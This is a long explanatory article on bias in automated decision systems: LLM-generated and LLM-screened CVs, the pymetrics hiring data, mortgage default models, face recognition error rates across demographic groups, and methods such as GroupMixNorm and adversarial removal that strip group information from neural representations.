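Audits that only swap names assume that men and women submit the same CV, but a language model may write different CVs for men and women. In *Automating inequality?*, a classifier identified the sex given in the original prompt with 81% accuracy, even after the researchers had removed explicit references to it from the text. More specific information about education and experience reduced some of the differences in the text, but some differences in how models assessed it remained.

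Stanford University (2025) describes a study in Nature with a similar finding for age. When ChatGPT wrote résumés for invented people, it made the women younger and less experienced than the men. It also gave higher ratings to older men. Deleting names before screening would not remove these differences, and an applicant might never know that the model had made her sound less experienced.

### Who loses?

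Pandey and colleagues say that networks learn group features and that the under-represented group then suffers. Karvonen and Marks provide strong evidence that language models can use such features, but the models in their experiments disadvantaged white and male candidates. Neither group is under-represented in the usual sense in information technology, the field the résumés came from.

The results for occupations fit the claim better. If women are rarely carpenters in the training text, a model can predict that text better by linking carpentry with men, and the link may carry over to hiring. Which group is disadvantaged then depends on the job. A man applying to be a nurse, for example, belongs to the under-represented group, even though men hold most jobs in other fields.

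The preference for Black candidates and women is harder to explain as a direct result of predicting text. Later training is a plausible cause, but these studies do not isolate its effect. They do show that a language model does not always disadvantage the group with few examples or few favourable outcomes in the data.

A model that favors a group employers have often rejected still treats applicants unequally. If it rejects a white man because of his name, he loses an interview for a reason unrelated to his work. Whether such preferences could be justified as a remedy for past discrimination is a separate question, but an employer who has told the model to ignore race and gender has not chosen that remedy.

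### What happened to real applicants

Audits test how models respond to matched CVs and don't measure what happens to real applicants. Legal interest in deployed systems has grown. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells screening software, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

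The largest body of evidence comes from a different vendor, pymetrics. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications that pymetrics had screened for 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. A classifier scored applicants on how they played 12 or 16 online games, rather than on their CVs. The games were designed to measure traits such as planning, trust and willingness to take risks.

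For each client, pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database, based on how they played a set of games. The classifier therefore measured how closely a person's play resembled that of existing staff rather than how well the person would do the job. If most of those employees were white, and white players tended to play some of the games differently, the classifier could lower its error by giving higher scores to that style of play.

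The company tried to remove bias from every model. Outside researchers paid by the company inspected seven models and found that all had been trained with constraints against adverse impact. Applicants who scored above 0.5 received a recommendation. Employers could still consider the others, but were unlikely to because each position drew an average of 2,404 applications.

The table shows the results for applicants who reported their race. Bommasani and colleagues counted a position as having adverse impact on a group if it failed the four-fifths rule for that group and the difference was statistically significant. They analysed only positions with at least 30 applicants who reported their race.

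| Group | Recommended, all positions together | Positions analysed | Positions with adverse impact | After correction for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

Across all positions combined, Black applicants were recommended at 90% of the rate of white applicants, which is above the four-fifths threshold. But about 82 of the 772 positions had adverse impact on Black applicants, even after a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms to 5%. Those positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. Bommasani and colleagues calculate that if Black applicants to these positions were recommended at the same rate as the most-selected group, another 11,513 applications would succeed. The corresponding figure for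 Asian applicants is 29,320.

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives the example of a system that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, so that the two biases cancel out. In the pymetrics data, dilution probably mattered more than cancellation, because very few positions had adverse impact on white applicants. To illustrate dilution, suppose ten positions each have 100 Black and 100 white applicants, and every position selects 60% of the white applicants. If nine positions select 56% of the Black applicants and one selects 36%, the overall ratio of Black to white selection rates is 0.90, although the ratio for that one position is 0.60.

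Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend checking each position separately. New York City requires bias audits of hiring software, but the example in its guidance appears to combine data from different positions and employers. Carrasco Farré similarly recommends that audits in Europe examine one occupation at a time.

### Outcomes without an explanation

The pymetrics study measures outcomes and does not show what the classifiers encode. The classifiers may have learned patterns of play that identify race. They may also have given higher scores for something that differed between groups, such as familiarity with online games, without distinguishing between Black and white applicants who played the same way. The attempted debiasing could have failed because later applicants differed from the people in the training data (distribution shift).

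Bommasani and colleagues also had no independent measure of who would have done the job well and did not know whom the employers hired. Adverse impact can justify an investigation, but it does not by itself prove illegal discrimination. More than 60% of applicants did not report belonging to one of the four racial groups, so the study probably misses some affected applicants and positions.

The same people also tended to be rejected repeatedly. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendation. If the decisions had been independent, each with the average rejection rate of 41.8%, about 0.02% would have received none. Similar decisions are unsurprising, because different classifiers used many of the same game results, which pymetrics kept for 330 days, and some employers shared a classifier.

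For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed the invented applications that Kline, Rose and Walters had sent to 108 large employers. Repeated rejections were about as common as independent decisions would predict. But Kline, Rose and Walters had made the applications equally appealing, so there were no weak candidates whom every employer would reject. Some of the repeated rejections at pymetrics could reflect real differences in suitability, though the study cannot show how many.

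## Lending and face recognition

The pymetrics data could not show whether the classifiers recognised race or only rewarded traits that differed between racial groups. Researchers studying US mortgages have tried to distinguish these two possibilities. In face recognition, a network can also work badly for a group because it never learned to tell the group's members apart.

### Two ways a better model can widen a gap

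In *Predictably Unequal*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) used US mortgage data to predict which borrowers would default. They compared logistic regression, the traditional method, with more flexible machine-learning models such as a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

A flexible model can affect racial groups differently in two ways. One is triangulation, in which the model combines other characteristics to reconstruct one that the lender left out, such as race, and uses it to lower its error. Pandey and colleagues explain discrimination this way.

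The other way is greater flexibility in general. Suppose default depends only on debt, and in the same way for everyone. The default rate is 3% for borrowers with low or medium debt and 9% for those with high debt. Groups A and B are the same size and have the same average debt, but most A borrowers have medium debt, while most B borrowers have either low or high debt.

| | Low debt | Medium debt | High debt |
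|---|---|---|---|
| Share of group A | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Share of group B | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Risk predicted by the best straight-line formula | 1.5% | 4.5% | 7.5% |
| Risk predicted by a flexible model | 3% | 3% | 9% |

The straight-line formula predicts an average risk of 4.5% for both groups. The flexible model predicts 3.6% for A and 5.4% for B, which are the true rates. Switching to the flexible model lowers predicted risk for 80% of A borrowers but only 20% of B borrowers. The flexible model predicts the same risk for people with the same debt, and knowing their group would not improve its predictions.

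### Who gained from better predictions

Fuster and colleagues found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the switch to machine learning. In their simulation of a simple mortgage market, where lenders set interest rates according to predicted risk, machine learning widened the differences in rates between and within racial groups. They attribute these changes mainly to flexibility and less to triangulation.

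Researchers can separate the effect of a model's flexibility from the effect of reconstructing race by comparing models that receive the borrower's race with models that don't. When a model receives race directly, reconstructing it adds no information, so if the flexible model still gives different results from the simple one, the difference must come from flexibility.

The size of each share can depend on the order of the comparisons. In the example above, adding group membership to the straight-line formula would lower every A borrower's predicted risk by 0.9 percentage points and raise every B borrower's by 0.9. That would produce the whole 1.8-point gap before the switch to the flexible model, so the full gap would be attributed to race. Switching to the flexible model first would leave none of the gap to attribute to race. Adding race to a simple model may make up for a curve that the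 model can't fit.

The result also depends on how lenders recorded past loans. Default is a more objective outcome than a manager's opinion of an employee, but only people who received a mortgage can default on one. A higher interest rate can make default more likely, so past discrimination in pricing could appear in the records as a real difference in risk.

### What carries over to neural networks

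Logistic regression and random forests use the columns a lender gives them and, unlike deep networks, do not learn a representation. The mortgage results therefore provide no evidence on the third link, whether training makes a network encode the group.

A neural network can work in both ways, because it is also flexible and can also combine clues to a person's race. The share due to each could be quite different, though, because a network can take an applicant's own words as input, and these may reveal more about the applicant than a few financial figures. Du and colleagues mention credit-scoring networks that take raw text as input and encode demographic information about its writers, but this doesn't show that the networks use that information.

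Some recent lending research does use neural networks, but to model lenders' decisions. In *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age* (2024, revised January 2026), Cong, Guo and colleagues used models based on BERT to represent how lenders decide on a large online credit platform. They also examined how the quality of an applicant's writing matters for different groups of borrowers. Human assessors judged that language models such as ChatGPT made loan applications better written.

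A network trained to predict lenders' decisions can lower its error by copying their prejudices, as the hiring networks did in FairCVtest. If it is trained to predict repayments instead, copying those prejudices does not lower its error unless they also affected who repaid. A lender checking whether a network discriminates therefore has to find out whether it was trained to predict decisions or repayments.

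### Telling faces apart

A face recognition network turns a photograph into a list of numbers, often called a template. To check whether two photographs show the same person, the system measures how similar their templates are and accepts the match if the similarity reaches a threshold. It makes an error called a false match when it accepts photographs of two different people, and one called a false non-match when it rejects two photographs of the same person.

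Suppose a network describes each face by ten yes-or-no features and declares a match if all ten agree. Within each group, the features are independent. In group A, half of the people have each feature, so two strangers from A agree on all ten with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. In group B, 90% of people have each feature. Two strangers from B agree on any one feature with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and on all ten with probability 0.82¹⁰, or about 1 in 7.

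The network applies the same rule to everyone without needing to identify their group. It produces false matches in B because its features vary too little among B's members. A probe could still identify many members of B, since someone with all ten features is far more likely to come from B than from A. This information about group membership is a by-product of the features and does not cause the false matches.

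Training a network to minimise average error can produce such features when most of the training faces come from A, for the same reason that it favours the majority's patterns in general. In *SensitiveLoss*, Serna, Morales and colleagues (2020) estimated that, on average, about 75% of the content in the most popular face databases showed people of European origin and 9% showed people of East Asian origin.

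*Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, did much to draw public attention to such gaps. They tested three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Du and colleagues report that the error rate reached 34.7% for women with darker skin but never exceeded 0.8% for men with lighter skin. Guessing gender differs from recognising a particular person. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition software, complains in *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) that news coverage confuses the two.

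### Retraining the last step

Serna and colleagues tested three existing face recognition networks on DiveFace, a collection of 72,000 photographs with equal numbers of people from six groups. They then added one new layer to each network and trained only that layer.

The training used sets of three photographs: an anchor A, another photograph P of the same person, and a photograph N of somebody else. In the standard form of this method, the loss for each set is

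loss = max(0, d(A, P)² − d(A, N)² + Δ)

where d is the distance between two templates and Δ is a safety margin. The loss is zero once the stranger is further away than the matching photograph by at least the margin. The researchers drew equal numbers of people from each group and trained on sets where the stranger was further away, but by less than the margin. A group whose members the network struggles to tell apart supplies more of these near-misses, so it has more influence on the new layer.

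The table gives equal error rates, in per cent, before and after the change. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the false match rate equals the false non-match rate.

| Group, by origin | VGG-Face | ResNet-50 | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| European, men | 1.62 → 1.84 | 0.63 → 0.84 | 0.79 → 0.71 |
| European, women | 1.76 → 1.98 | 0.73 → 0.90 | 0.85 → 0.67 |
| African or Indian, men | 2.06 → 1.63 | 0.88 → 0.74 | 1.11 → 1.08 |
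| African or Indian, women | 2.33 → 1.77 | 1.41 → 1.21 | 1.98 → 1.79 |
| East Asian, men | 2.53 → 1.38 | 0.99 → 0.58 | 1.34 → 1.24 |
| East Asian, women | 3.15 → 1.44 | 1.26 → 0.60 | 1.27 → 1.17 |
| Average | 2.24 → 1.67 | 0.98 → 0.81 | 1.22 → 1.11 |

With VGG-Face, East Asian women went from the highest error rate to the second lowest. In two of the networks, part of the improvement came with higher error rates for people of European origin. This did not happen in ArcFace, which changed little overall. On two other face collections, the method lowered the error rates of every group.

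Templates made from two photographs of the same person were about equally close in every group, but templates of different people were closer together in some groups than in others. We would expect this if the errors arose because the networks relied on features that vary too little among people in those groups.

The new layer could only recombine numbers that the network had already computed, so those numbers must have contained much of the information needed to distinguish East Asian faces. The original comparison had given that information too little weight.

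When Serna and colleagues plotted ResNet-50's templates, the faces formed three clusters that closely followed ethnic origin, although nobody had trained the network to recognise it. The clusters remained after the new layer had reduced the errors, so the improvement did not come from hiding ethnicity. As with age in chest X-rays, how clearly a network encoded a group did not reliably predict how badly it performed on that group.

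The experiment doesn't establish how much of the original gap came from unbalanced training data. The new layer was trained on photographs of different people from the same collection as the test photographs, so some of the gain may have come from training on that type of photograph. Training the same layer on mostly European faces would have been a useful comparison. A group's scarcity in the training data also doesn't fully explain its error rate. In the database used to train ResNet-50, women of African or Indian origin were more common than East Asian men or women, yet ResNet-50 made more errors on the women of African or Indian origin.

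### Error rates today

These networks are now old, and face recognition has become much more accurate. In *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) describes a test with a gallery of 12 million people that included a 2004 portrait of him. Current software could find him from a full-profile photograph taken ten years later.

Large differences in face recognition errors remain between groups. In 2019, NIST found that false match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates often differed by less than a factor of 3. In its 2025 summary, NIST still described the differences in false matches as much larger than those in false non-matches. False matches are generally more common for Asian and African people, women, the old and the very young.

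Grother reports one algorithm's false match rates for pairs of men aged 20 to 35 born in the same country. The algorithm's threshold was set to produce about one false match in 33,000 comparisons overall.

| Country of birth | False match rate |
|---|---|
| Poland | 1 in 24,000 |
| India | 1 in 3,700 |
| Mexico | 1 in 2,600 |
| Vietnam | 1 in 1,600 |
| Ghana | 1 in 1,550 |

With the same algorithm and threshold, the rate was about 1 in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. These figures are for one algorithm and are not an average of current software.

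Small error rates add up when a system compares one face with a whole database. NIST gives a hypothetical example of a database with 20,000 women and 80,000 men. If the false match rate is 1 in 100,000 between women and 1 in 10 million between men, a search for a woman who isn't in the database produces 0.2 false matches on average, compared with 0.008 for a man. Each search for a woman therefore produces 25 times as many false matches on average, although women are a fifth of the database.

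In NIST's tests of such searches, the gap in false alarms between groups depended heavily on the algorithm. With one algorithm, searches for East Asian women produced false alarms about 200 times as often as searches for East European women. With another, no group of women or men had more than three times the East European women's rate. The test database contained 3.4 times as many East Asian women as East European women, which created more chances for a false match. Adjusting for this reduces the factor of 200 to roughly 60.

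### Causes inside and outside the network

According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false matches can be more common in a group because the training data contained too few of its members. NIST also notes that developers have not trained their algorithms to equalise false match rates. But NIST tests commercial software without access to the training data or the internal features, so its measurements can't confirm this explanation for any particular algorithm.

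Some faces may also be harder to tell apart whatever the training data contain. Grother quotes Apple's warning that false matches are more likely among children under 13, because their distinctive features may not have fully developed.

False non-matches often have a cause outside the network. Poor lighting can leave dark skin underexposed, and a camera at the wrong height captures very tall or short people at an angle. Better training may help a network match such photographs, but a better camera set-up would address the cause.

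A single threshold turns these differences into unequal treatment. The operator usually takes the threshold from the developer, who may have tested it on a different mix of people. NIST recommends setting it for the group with the most false matches. This stricter threshold protects that group but also rejects more genuine matches.

Whom a false match harms depends on how face recognition is used. At an airline gate, it may let the wrong person board, while in a shop that scans customers for suspected thieves, it harms an innocent customer. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes how the pharmacy chain Rite Aid confronted and sometimes banned customers after false matches. US regulators barred the company from using face recognition in its stores for five years, noting higher false match rates in stores that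 served mainly Black and Asian communities.

By March 2026, at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States had been linked to face recognition errors. Police mistakes also contributed. Police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

### When recognising the group does no harm

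Training encourages a face recognition network to learn features that reveal race, because two people of different races cannot be the same person. In Grother's figures, the algorithm confused a Polish man with a Ghanaian man at most about once in a million comparisons, but it confused two Ghanaian men about once in 1,550. Features that separate the groups therefore lower the average error, but they don't help tell one Ghanaian man from another. The false matches come from a shortage of features that distinguish people within the group, so the fourth link in Pandey and colleagues' explanation, harmful use of group information, is missing.

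In lending, a model can infer a borrower's group from other data and predict a higher risk because of it, which fits their explanation much better. But in the mortgage results, most of the wider gap is attributed to the model's flexibility, which can affect groups unequally even when knowing a borrower's race would not improve the prediction.

More data would also affect the two settings differently. A network trained on enough photographs of Ghanaian men could learn to tell them apart, which should shrink the gap in errors. More mortgage records would let a model estimate each borrower's risk more precisely, but the gap in predicted risk would persist as long as one group really defaulted more often.

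## What happens when group information is removed

If a network discriminates because it has learned to recognise a group, removing information about the group should make its decisions fairer. It should also make the network less accurate on data like its training data, since the network learned this information because it helped lower the average error. Removal is therefore both a remedy and a test of the claim. The results can be misleading, however, if the method leaves some of the information behind or damages other information.

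### Deleting the attribute

The simplest approach is to delete the column marked "sex" before training. In the earlier records of 500 men and 500 women, 60% of the men and 20% of the women did well. Suppose 80% of the men and 20% of the women belong to a certain sports club, and that among people of the same sex, membership doesn't predict job performance. A model that sees only club membership predicts a 52% chance of success for members and 28% for everyone else. If the employer selects everyone whose predicted chance is above 50%, it selects 80% of the men and 20% of the women. That gap of 60 percentage points is wider than the 40-point gap in the records.

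The employer could delete the club too, but other clues would remain. Three clues of this strength, independent of one another within each sex, would identify the sex of 90% of applicants. For this reason, *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) warns that a predictor can be biased even if it never receives the attribute. Nobody knows which details to delete from an X-ray, so researchers try to remove group information from the representation instead.

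### How GroupMixNorm works

Pandey and colleagues add a layer, GroupMixNorm, between the ordinary layers of a network. For each batch of training examples, it does the following to every feature:

1. Calculate the feature's mean and standard deviation separately for each group, giving μ₁ and σ₁ for men and μ₂ and σ₂ for women.
2. Draw a random number λ between 0 and 1 and use it to mix the groups' statistics:

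   γ = λσ₁ + (1 − λ)σ₂

   β = λμ₁ + (1 − λ)μ₂

3. Measure how far each person's value z lies from the mean of their own group g, in standard deviations, and place them equally far from the mixed mean:

   ẑ = γ × (z − μ_g) / σ_g + β

4. Pass the new values to the next layer.

After training, the layer is switched off and passes on the original values, so an employer doesn't need to know an applicant's sex.

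Suppose a feature has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 among men, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 among women. A man with a value of 3 and a woman with a value of 0.5 are both one standard deviation above their group's mean. If λ is 0.9, the mixed mean is 1.8 and the mixed standard deviation is 0.95, so both people get a value of 2.75. If λ is 0.1, both get 0.75. Pandey and colleagues draw λ from a distribution in which about four draws in five are below 0.1 or above 0.9, so a batch's mixed mean and standard deviation are usually close to those of one group.

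During training, GroupMixNorm equalises each feature's mean and spread across groups, so later layers cannot use differences in either to lower the error. But combinations of features may still reveal the group. If two features rise together among men and move in opposite directions among women, each can have the same mean and spread in both sexes while their product indicates a person's sex. The formula also doesn't penalise earlier layers for producing different averages for men and women, so any difference they still produce reaches the later layers once GroupMixNorm is off.

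### Results on incomes and hair

Pandey and colleagues tested the layer on the Adult dataset of census income records. They measured performance by average precision, which is higher when a model ranks true high earners above everyone else. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one about 0.24, the share of high earners in the data. With GroupMixNorm, the network scored 0.77, and the gaps between men and women were below 0.03 on demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. The researchers report that the layer had little effect on average precision and gave smaller gaps than the other training methods they tried.

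On CelebA, where the task was to recognise wavy hair, GroupMixNorm roughly matched the best competing method on each fairness measure and kept a high average precision. Fair Mixup, one of the competing methods, needed a separate version for each of two measures, and each version did well on only one of them.

The layer also worked in two less standard tests on the Adult data. In the first, Pandey and colleagues trained a network on Black and white people only, then tested it on people of other races as well, and its gaps were smaller than those of the competing methods. In the second test, adding the layer to an already biased network and retraining it on a fifth of the data reduced the bias.

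These results are promising, but they cover a narrow set of tasks. Pandey and colleagues took the main settings for competing methods from the papers that introduced them, and different settings might have suited these experiments better. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a proposal for documenting methods that reduce bias, cites researchers who judged the Adult dataset unsuitable for comparing such methods.

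### Training against an adversary

Adversarial removal uses a second network, the adversary, which tries to predict a person's group from the representation. The adversary learns to do this as well as it can, while the main network's layers learn to minimise

task loss − ρ × adversary's loss

Because of the minus sign, training changes those layers to increase the adversary's error, and ρ sets how much weight this gets relative to the task. The reversed gradient in shortcut testing and the adversarial training of the résumé scorer work the same way.

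If no adversary could predict group membership from the representation better than by guessing, any classifier that used only the representation would select both groups at the same rate. A real adversary has limited capacity, so a stronger probe may find group information that the adversary missed.

Zhao and Gordon tried adversarial removal on the Adult data. The error rates for men and women in the table are calculated from the sums and differences they report.

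| Strength of removal (ρ) | Gap in selection rates | Error, men | Error, women | Error, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 points | 19.5% | 8.0% | 15.7% |
| 0.1 | 19.0 | 19.7% | 8.1% | 15.9% |
| 1 | 11.3 | 19.6% | 9.0% | 16.2% |
| 5 | 3.2 | 20.1% | 9.5% | 16.6% |
| 50 | 2.8 | 23.6% | 12.4% | 20.1% |

Removal at a strength of 5 eliminated most of the gap and added less than one error per 100 people. This fits the claim that using group information makes a network slightly more accurate but produces a large gap. At a strength of 50, the network made many more errors about both sexes, and the gap hardly narrowed further.

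### Equal selection rates and unequal outcomes

Zhao and Gordon also proved that some errors are unavoidable. If a classifier selects both groups at the same rate, then

error₁ + error₂ ≥ |b₁ − b₂|

where error₁ and error₂ are the groups' error rates, and b₁ and b₂ are their base rates, the shares with a favourable recorded outcome. The proof is short. A group's error rate is at least the difference between the share selected and the share with a favourable outcome. Two groups with different base rates cannot both match the same selection rate, and their distances from it add up to at least the difference between the base rates.

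In the Adult data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women have high incomes. A classifier that selects the same share of each sex must therefore have error rates for men and women that add up to at least 19.7 percentage points. If it selects 20% of each, at least 11% of all men will be high earners it rejects, and at least 8.7% of all women will be low earners it selects. Allowing a small gap between the selection rates lowers this minimum total by the size of the gap.

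The errors in the table probably rose because removal also damaged information that helped to distinguish high earners from low earners of the same sex. The limit does not explain the increase, because even without removal, the error rates for men and women added up to 27.5 points, well above the minimum. The theorem therefore did not rule out reaching equal selection rates without additional errors.

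In the theorem, an error is a decision that doesn't match the recorded outcome. If there is label bias in those outcomes, some of the "errors" required for equal selection rates would be correct decisions.

Zhao and Gordon also show, however, that if the outcomes contain little noise and the best rule is nearly the same for both groups, making the groups' representations similar also makes their error rates similar. The Adult data don't seem to meet these conditions, because the gap between men's and women's error rates stayed between 10 and 12 points throughout.

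### Why removal cannot be both effective and harmless

Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, prove a broader limit that doesn't depend on base rates. They call removal effective if it eliminates group information that ordinary training would have encoded, and harmless if the representation keeps everything in the input that helps predict the outcome in the test data.

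The argument uses the earlier division of an input into x_Z, the features that the condition produces, and x_A, the features that reveal the group:

1. Assume that ordinary training encodes whatever helps to predict the outcome and ignores the rest. It then encodes x_A only if x_A improves predictions when x_Z is already known.
2. Removal can therefore be effective only if x_A improves predictions in the training data.
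3. A representation that contains no group information cannot depend on x_A. Removal can therefore be harmless only if x_A does not improve predictions in the test data.
4. If the training and test data follow the same distribution, x_A either improves predictions in both or in neither. Removal cannot be both effective and harmless.

So on similar data, either there was nothing useful to remove or the network loses something that helped it. The proof doesn't show how large the loss is, and it may be very small, as in the earlier example of CV gaps.

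The assumption about ordinary training is the weakest part of the proof, because real networks encode useless information. Glocker and colleagues could predict race from the representation of an untrained network, and the résumé scorer kept some information about gender after training on fair scores. Removing such information might not reduce accuracy, but if the network wasn't using it, removing it wouldn't make the decisions fairer.

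Jones and colleagues tested the prediction on the same eleven combinations of medical dataset and attribute as in the mislabelling experiment. When the training and test images came from the same source, adversarial removal either lowered accuracy or left it about the same, for both groups in every combination. Accuracy fell most where the group was hardest to recognise. Jones and colleagues suggest that signs of the group and signs of disease may be harder to separate in such images, so removing one damages the other.

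### Fair models that encode the group

An accurate breast cancer classifier gives many more positive results for women than for men, so its results alone reveal something about a patient's sex. Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) use this example in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* to argue that a fair model may have to encode group membership. A model that predicts many diseases at once reveals more, because each difference in disease rates provides another clue to the patient's group.

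They also argue that a representation without group information can treat people unfairly. Suppose doctors usually find a disease at a more advanced stage in men than in women. To make the two groups' representations look the same, a network has to give the same values to a severe case in a man and a milder case in a woman. GroupMixNorm did this in the earlier example when it gave the same new value to a man with a value of 3 and a woman with a value of 0.5. The unequal treatment then happens while the network builds the representation, where it is harder to notice.

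A weaker requirement is to match the representations of ill men with those of ill women, and of healthy men with those of healthy women. This allows the disease to be more common in one group and produces equalized odds, but it still hides differences in severity among ill patients. It also generally means that a predicted risk of 70% won't correspond to a 70% chance of disease in both groups.

Petersen and colleagues see a possible advantage in letting a network learn group information for itself, because it might learn only the physical differences that matter for the diagnosis, and on a continuous scale. This could suit mixed-race or nonbinary patients better than sorting them into fixed categories. The researchers admit that this is idealised. They also do not reject removal completely, since a mild penalty could keep a network from encoding a group more strongly than necessary.

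### Comparisons with well-tuned ordinary training

A new method for reducing bias often looks good in the paper that introduces it, partly because its developers tune it more carefully than the methods they compare it with. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, tried to avoid this by tuning every method separately on each of seven image datasets, six of people or their skin and one of birds. Most methods designed for fairness did not reliably beat well-tuned ordinary training.

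The benchmark included an adversarial removal method called LAFTR. On test images, it improved performance for both groups in three datasets and worsened it for both in one. In the other three, performance rose for the better-served group and fell for the worse-served group. Its best result was in judging whether a person's face was visible, where accuracy for the worse-served sex rose from 64.3% to 68.6%. When the task was to recognise malignant skin lesions, the AUC for the worse-served age group fell from 0.847 to 0.817.

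Tan and colleagues used the same wavy-hair task but did not test GroupMixNorm. Adversarial removal left accuracy at 86.6%, and the gap in accuracy between men and women only went from 6.8 to 6.9 percentage points. Another method, which penalised differences in selection rates directly, came much closer to demographic parity but reduced accuracy to 80.3%.

Some methods equalise groups by making the results worse for everyone, which researchers call levelling down. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) attributes this to choosing the most accurate model that satisfies an equality measure. Suppose a network detects a disease in 90% of ill men and 70% of ill women, because the women's scans are harder to read. Equal opportunity is satisfied if both rates are 90% or both are 70%. Raising the women's rate may cause many false alarms, so the most accurate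 way to equalise the rates may be to miss more ill men.

A representation can also look fair on the task used to create it but not on other tasks. *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (2024) describes tests in which classifiers used supposedly fair representations to predict new outcomes. On a health dataset, when the new outcome was only weakly related to the original, gaps in selection rates between groups could be larger than with an ordinary representation.

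### Moving to another hospital

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give stronger support for removal in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, using ordinary training and five alternatives, two of which were forms of adversarial removal. They measured fairness by the gap between groups in how often the networks missed disease.

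Networks that encoded a group more strongly tended to have larger gaps between groups. The correlation ranged from 0.59 to 0.82 across the five combinations of diagnosis and attribute with reported figures. When diagnosing an enlarged heart, ordinary networks had a gap of about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 or over. Adversarial removal could close this gap while keeping a similar AUC.

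This does not contradict the impossibility proof, because a network can lose some useful information without its AUC falling noticeably. Fairer networks also had other drawbacks. For the "no finding" result, for example, they tended to have larger differences between groups in how well their predicted probabilities matched the actual rates.

Yang and colleagues then tested the networks on X-rays from five other collections. The networks that diagnosed well on the original data usually diagnosed well on the new data too, but fairness on the original data predicted fairness on the new data much less reliably. The two were negatively correlated for five of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute, and only weakly positively correlated for another three.

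To see why, we can split the gap at a new hospital into three parts:

new gap = old gap + change in group 1's error − change in group 2's error

A network trained on CheXpert gave false "no finding" results to men and women at almost the same rate. When it was tested on MIMIC-CXR, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of about 3 points. Removing information about sex using the original data cannot guarantee that a new scanner or a new mix of patients will affect both sexes equally.

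A hospital buying a network usually has to choose one before testing it on the hospital's own patients. Yang and colleagues compared several ways to choose using only the original data. Among networks that diagnosed well, choosing those that encoded the least group information led to smaller average gaps between groups at the new sites than choosing those with the smallest gaps on the original data. Of the training methods, adversarial removal gave the smallest average gap at the new sites.

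Some of the published p-values are below 10⁻⁹⁰, which makes this evidence look more certain than it is. The 42 combinations of dataset, diagnosis and attribute cannot produce values that small on their own. The values appear to come from comparing 1,000 random resamplings of those combinations, which exaggerates the amount of evidence. Race could be tested in only one of the five new collections, because the other four did not record it.

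### When the link between group and outcome changes

Distribution shift explains much of the disagreement. Suppose a hospital has equal numbers of old and young patients, and 60% of the old and 20% of the young have a disease. A sign on the X-ray triples the odds of disease at any age. As in the earlier hiring example, which used the same figures, a network that uses age predicts an 82% chance of disease for old patients with the sign and 43% for young ones, while a network that ignores age predicts 67% for both.

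At this hospital, the network that uses age makes the correct predictions. At another hospital, where 40% of each age group have the disease, the correct prediction is 67% for everyone with the sign. With a cutoff of 50%, the network that uses age would miss every young patient there who has the disease, while the network that ignores age would detect the ones who have the sign.

A network that ignores age can still have a representation that contains information about age. At the first hospital, the sign is more common among old patients because more of them are ill, so a network that relies only on the sign still encodes age to some extent. Adversarial removal of age information, if too strong, would also weaken the network's representation of the sign.

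Jones and colleagues trained networks on medical images with three kinds of added bias, then tested them on images without it. Adversarial removal of group information helped the disadvantaged group when the bias had changed how the disease appeared in the images and group membership was easy to recognise. It gave little benefit when the bias was in disease rates or labels, and it made results worse for both groups when group membership was hard to recognise. These differences may help to explain why removal often helps less than expected, even when the data change between training and testing in a way that should favour it.

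Removing group information worked better against wrong labels in the résumé experiments. In those experiments, the bias was simple, sex was easy to recognise, and success meant finding qualified women rather than matching the biased scores.

A developer therefore has to judge which differences between groups will persist, and decide which of those the model should be allowed to use. Jones and colleagues point out that properly testing the removal of group information requires unbiased data, and that a developer who had such data could train on them instead.

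### Leaving the information in place

Other methods let the network recognise groups but change how much doing so helps in training, or how the employer uses the network's scores. Reweighting makes some training examples count more than others. In the records where 300 of 500 men and 100 of 500 women did well, one common scheme gives each successful woman a weight of 2, each successful man 2/3, each unsuccessful man 1.5 and each unsuccessful woman 0.75. The weighted records then contain 200 successes and 300 failures for each sex, so recognising sex alone no longer lowers the average error. Resampling does the same by repeating or leaving out examples.

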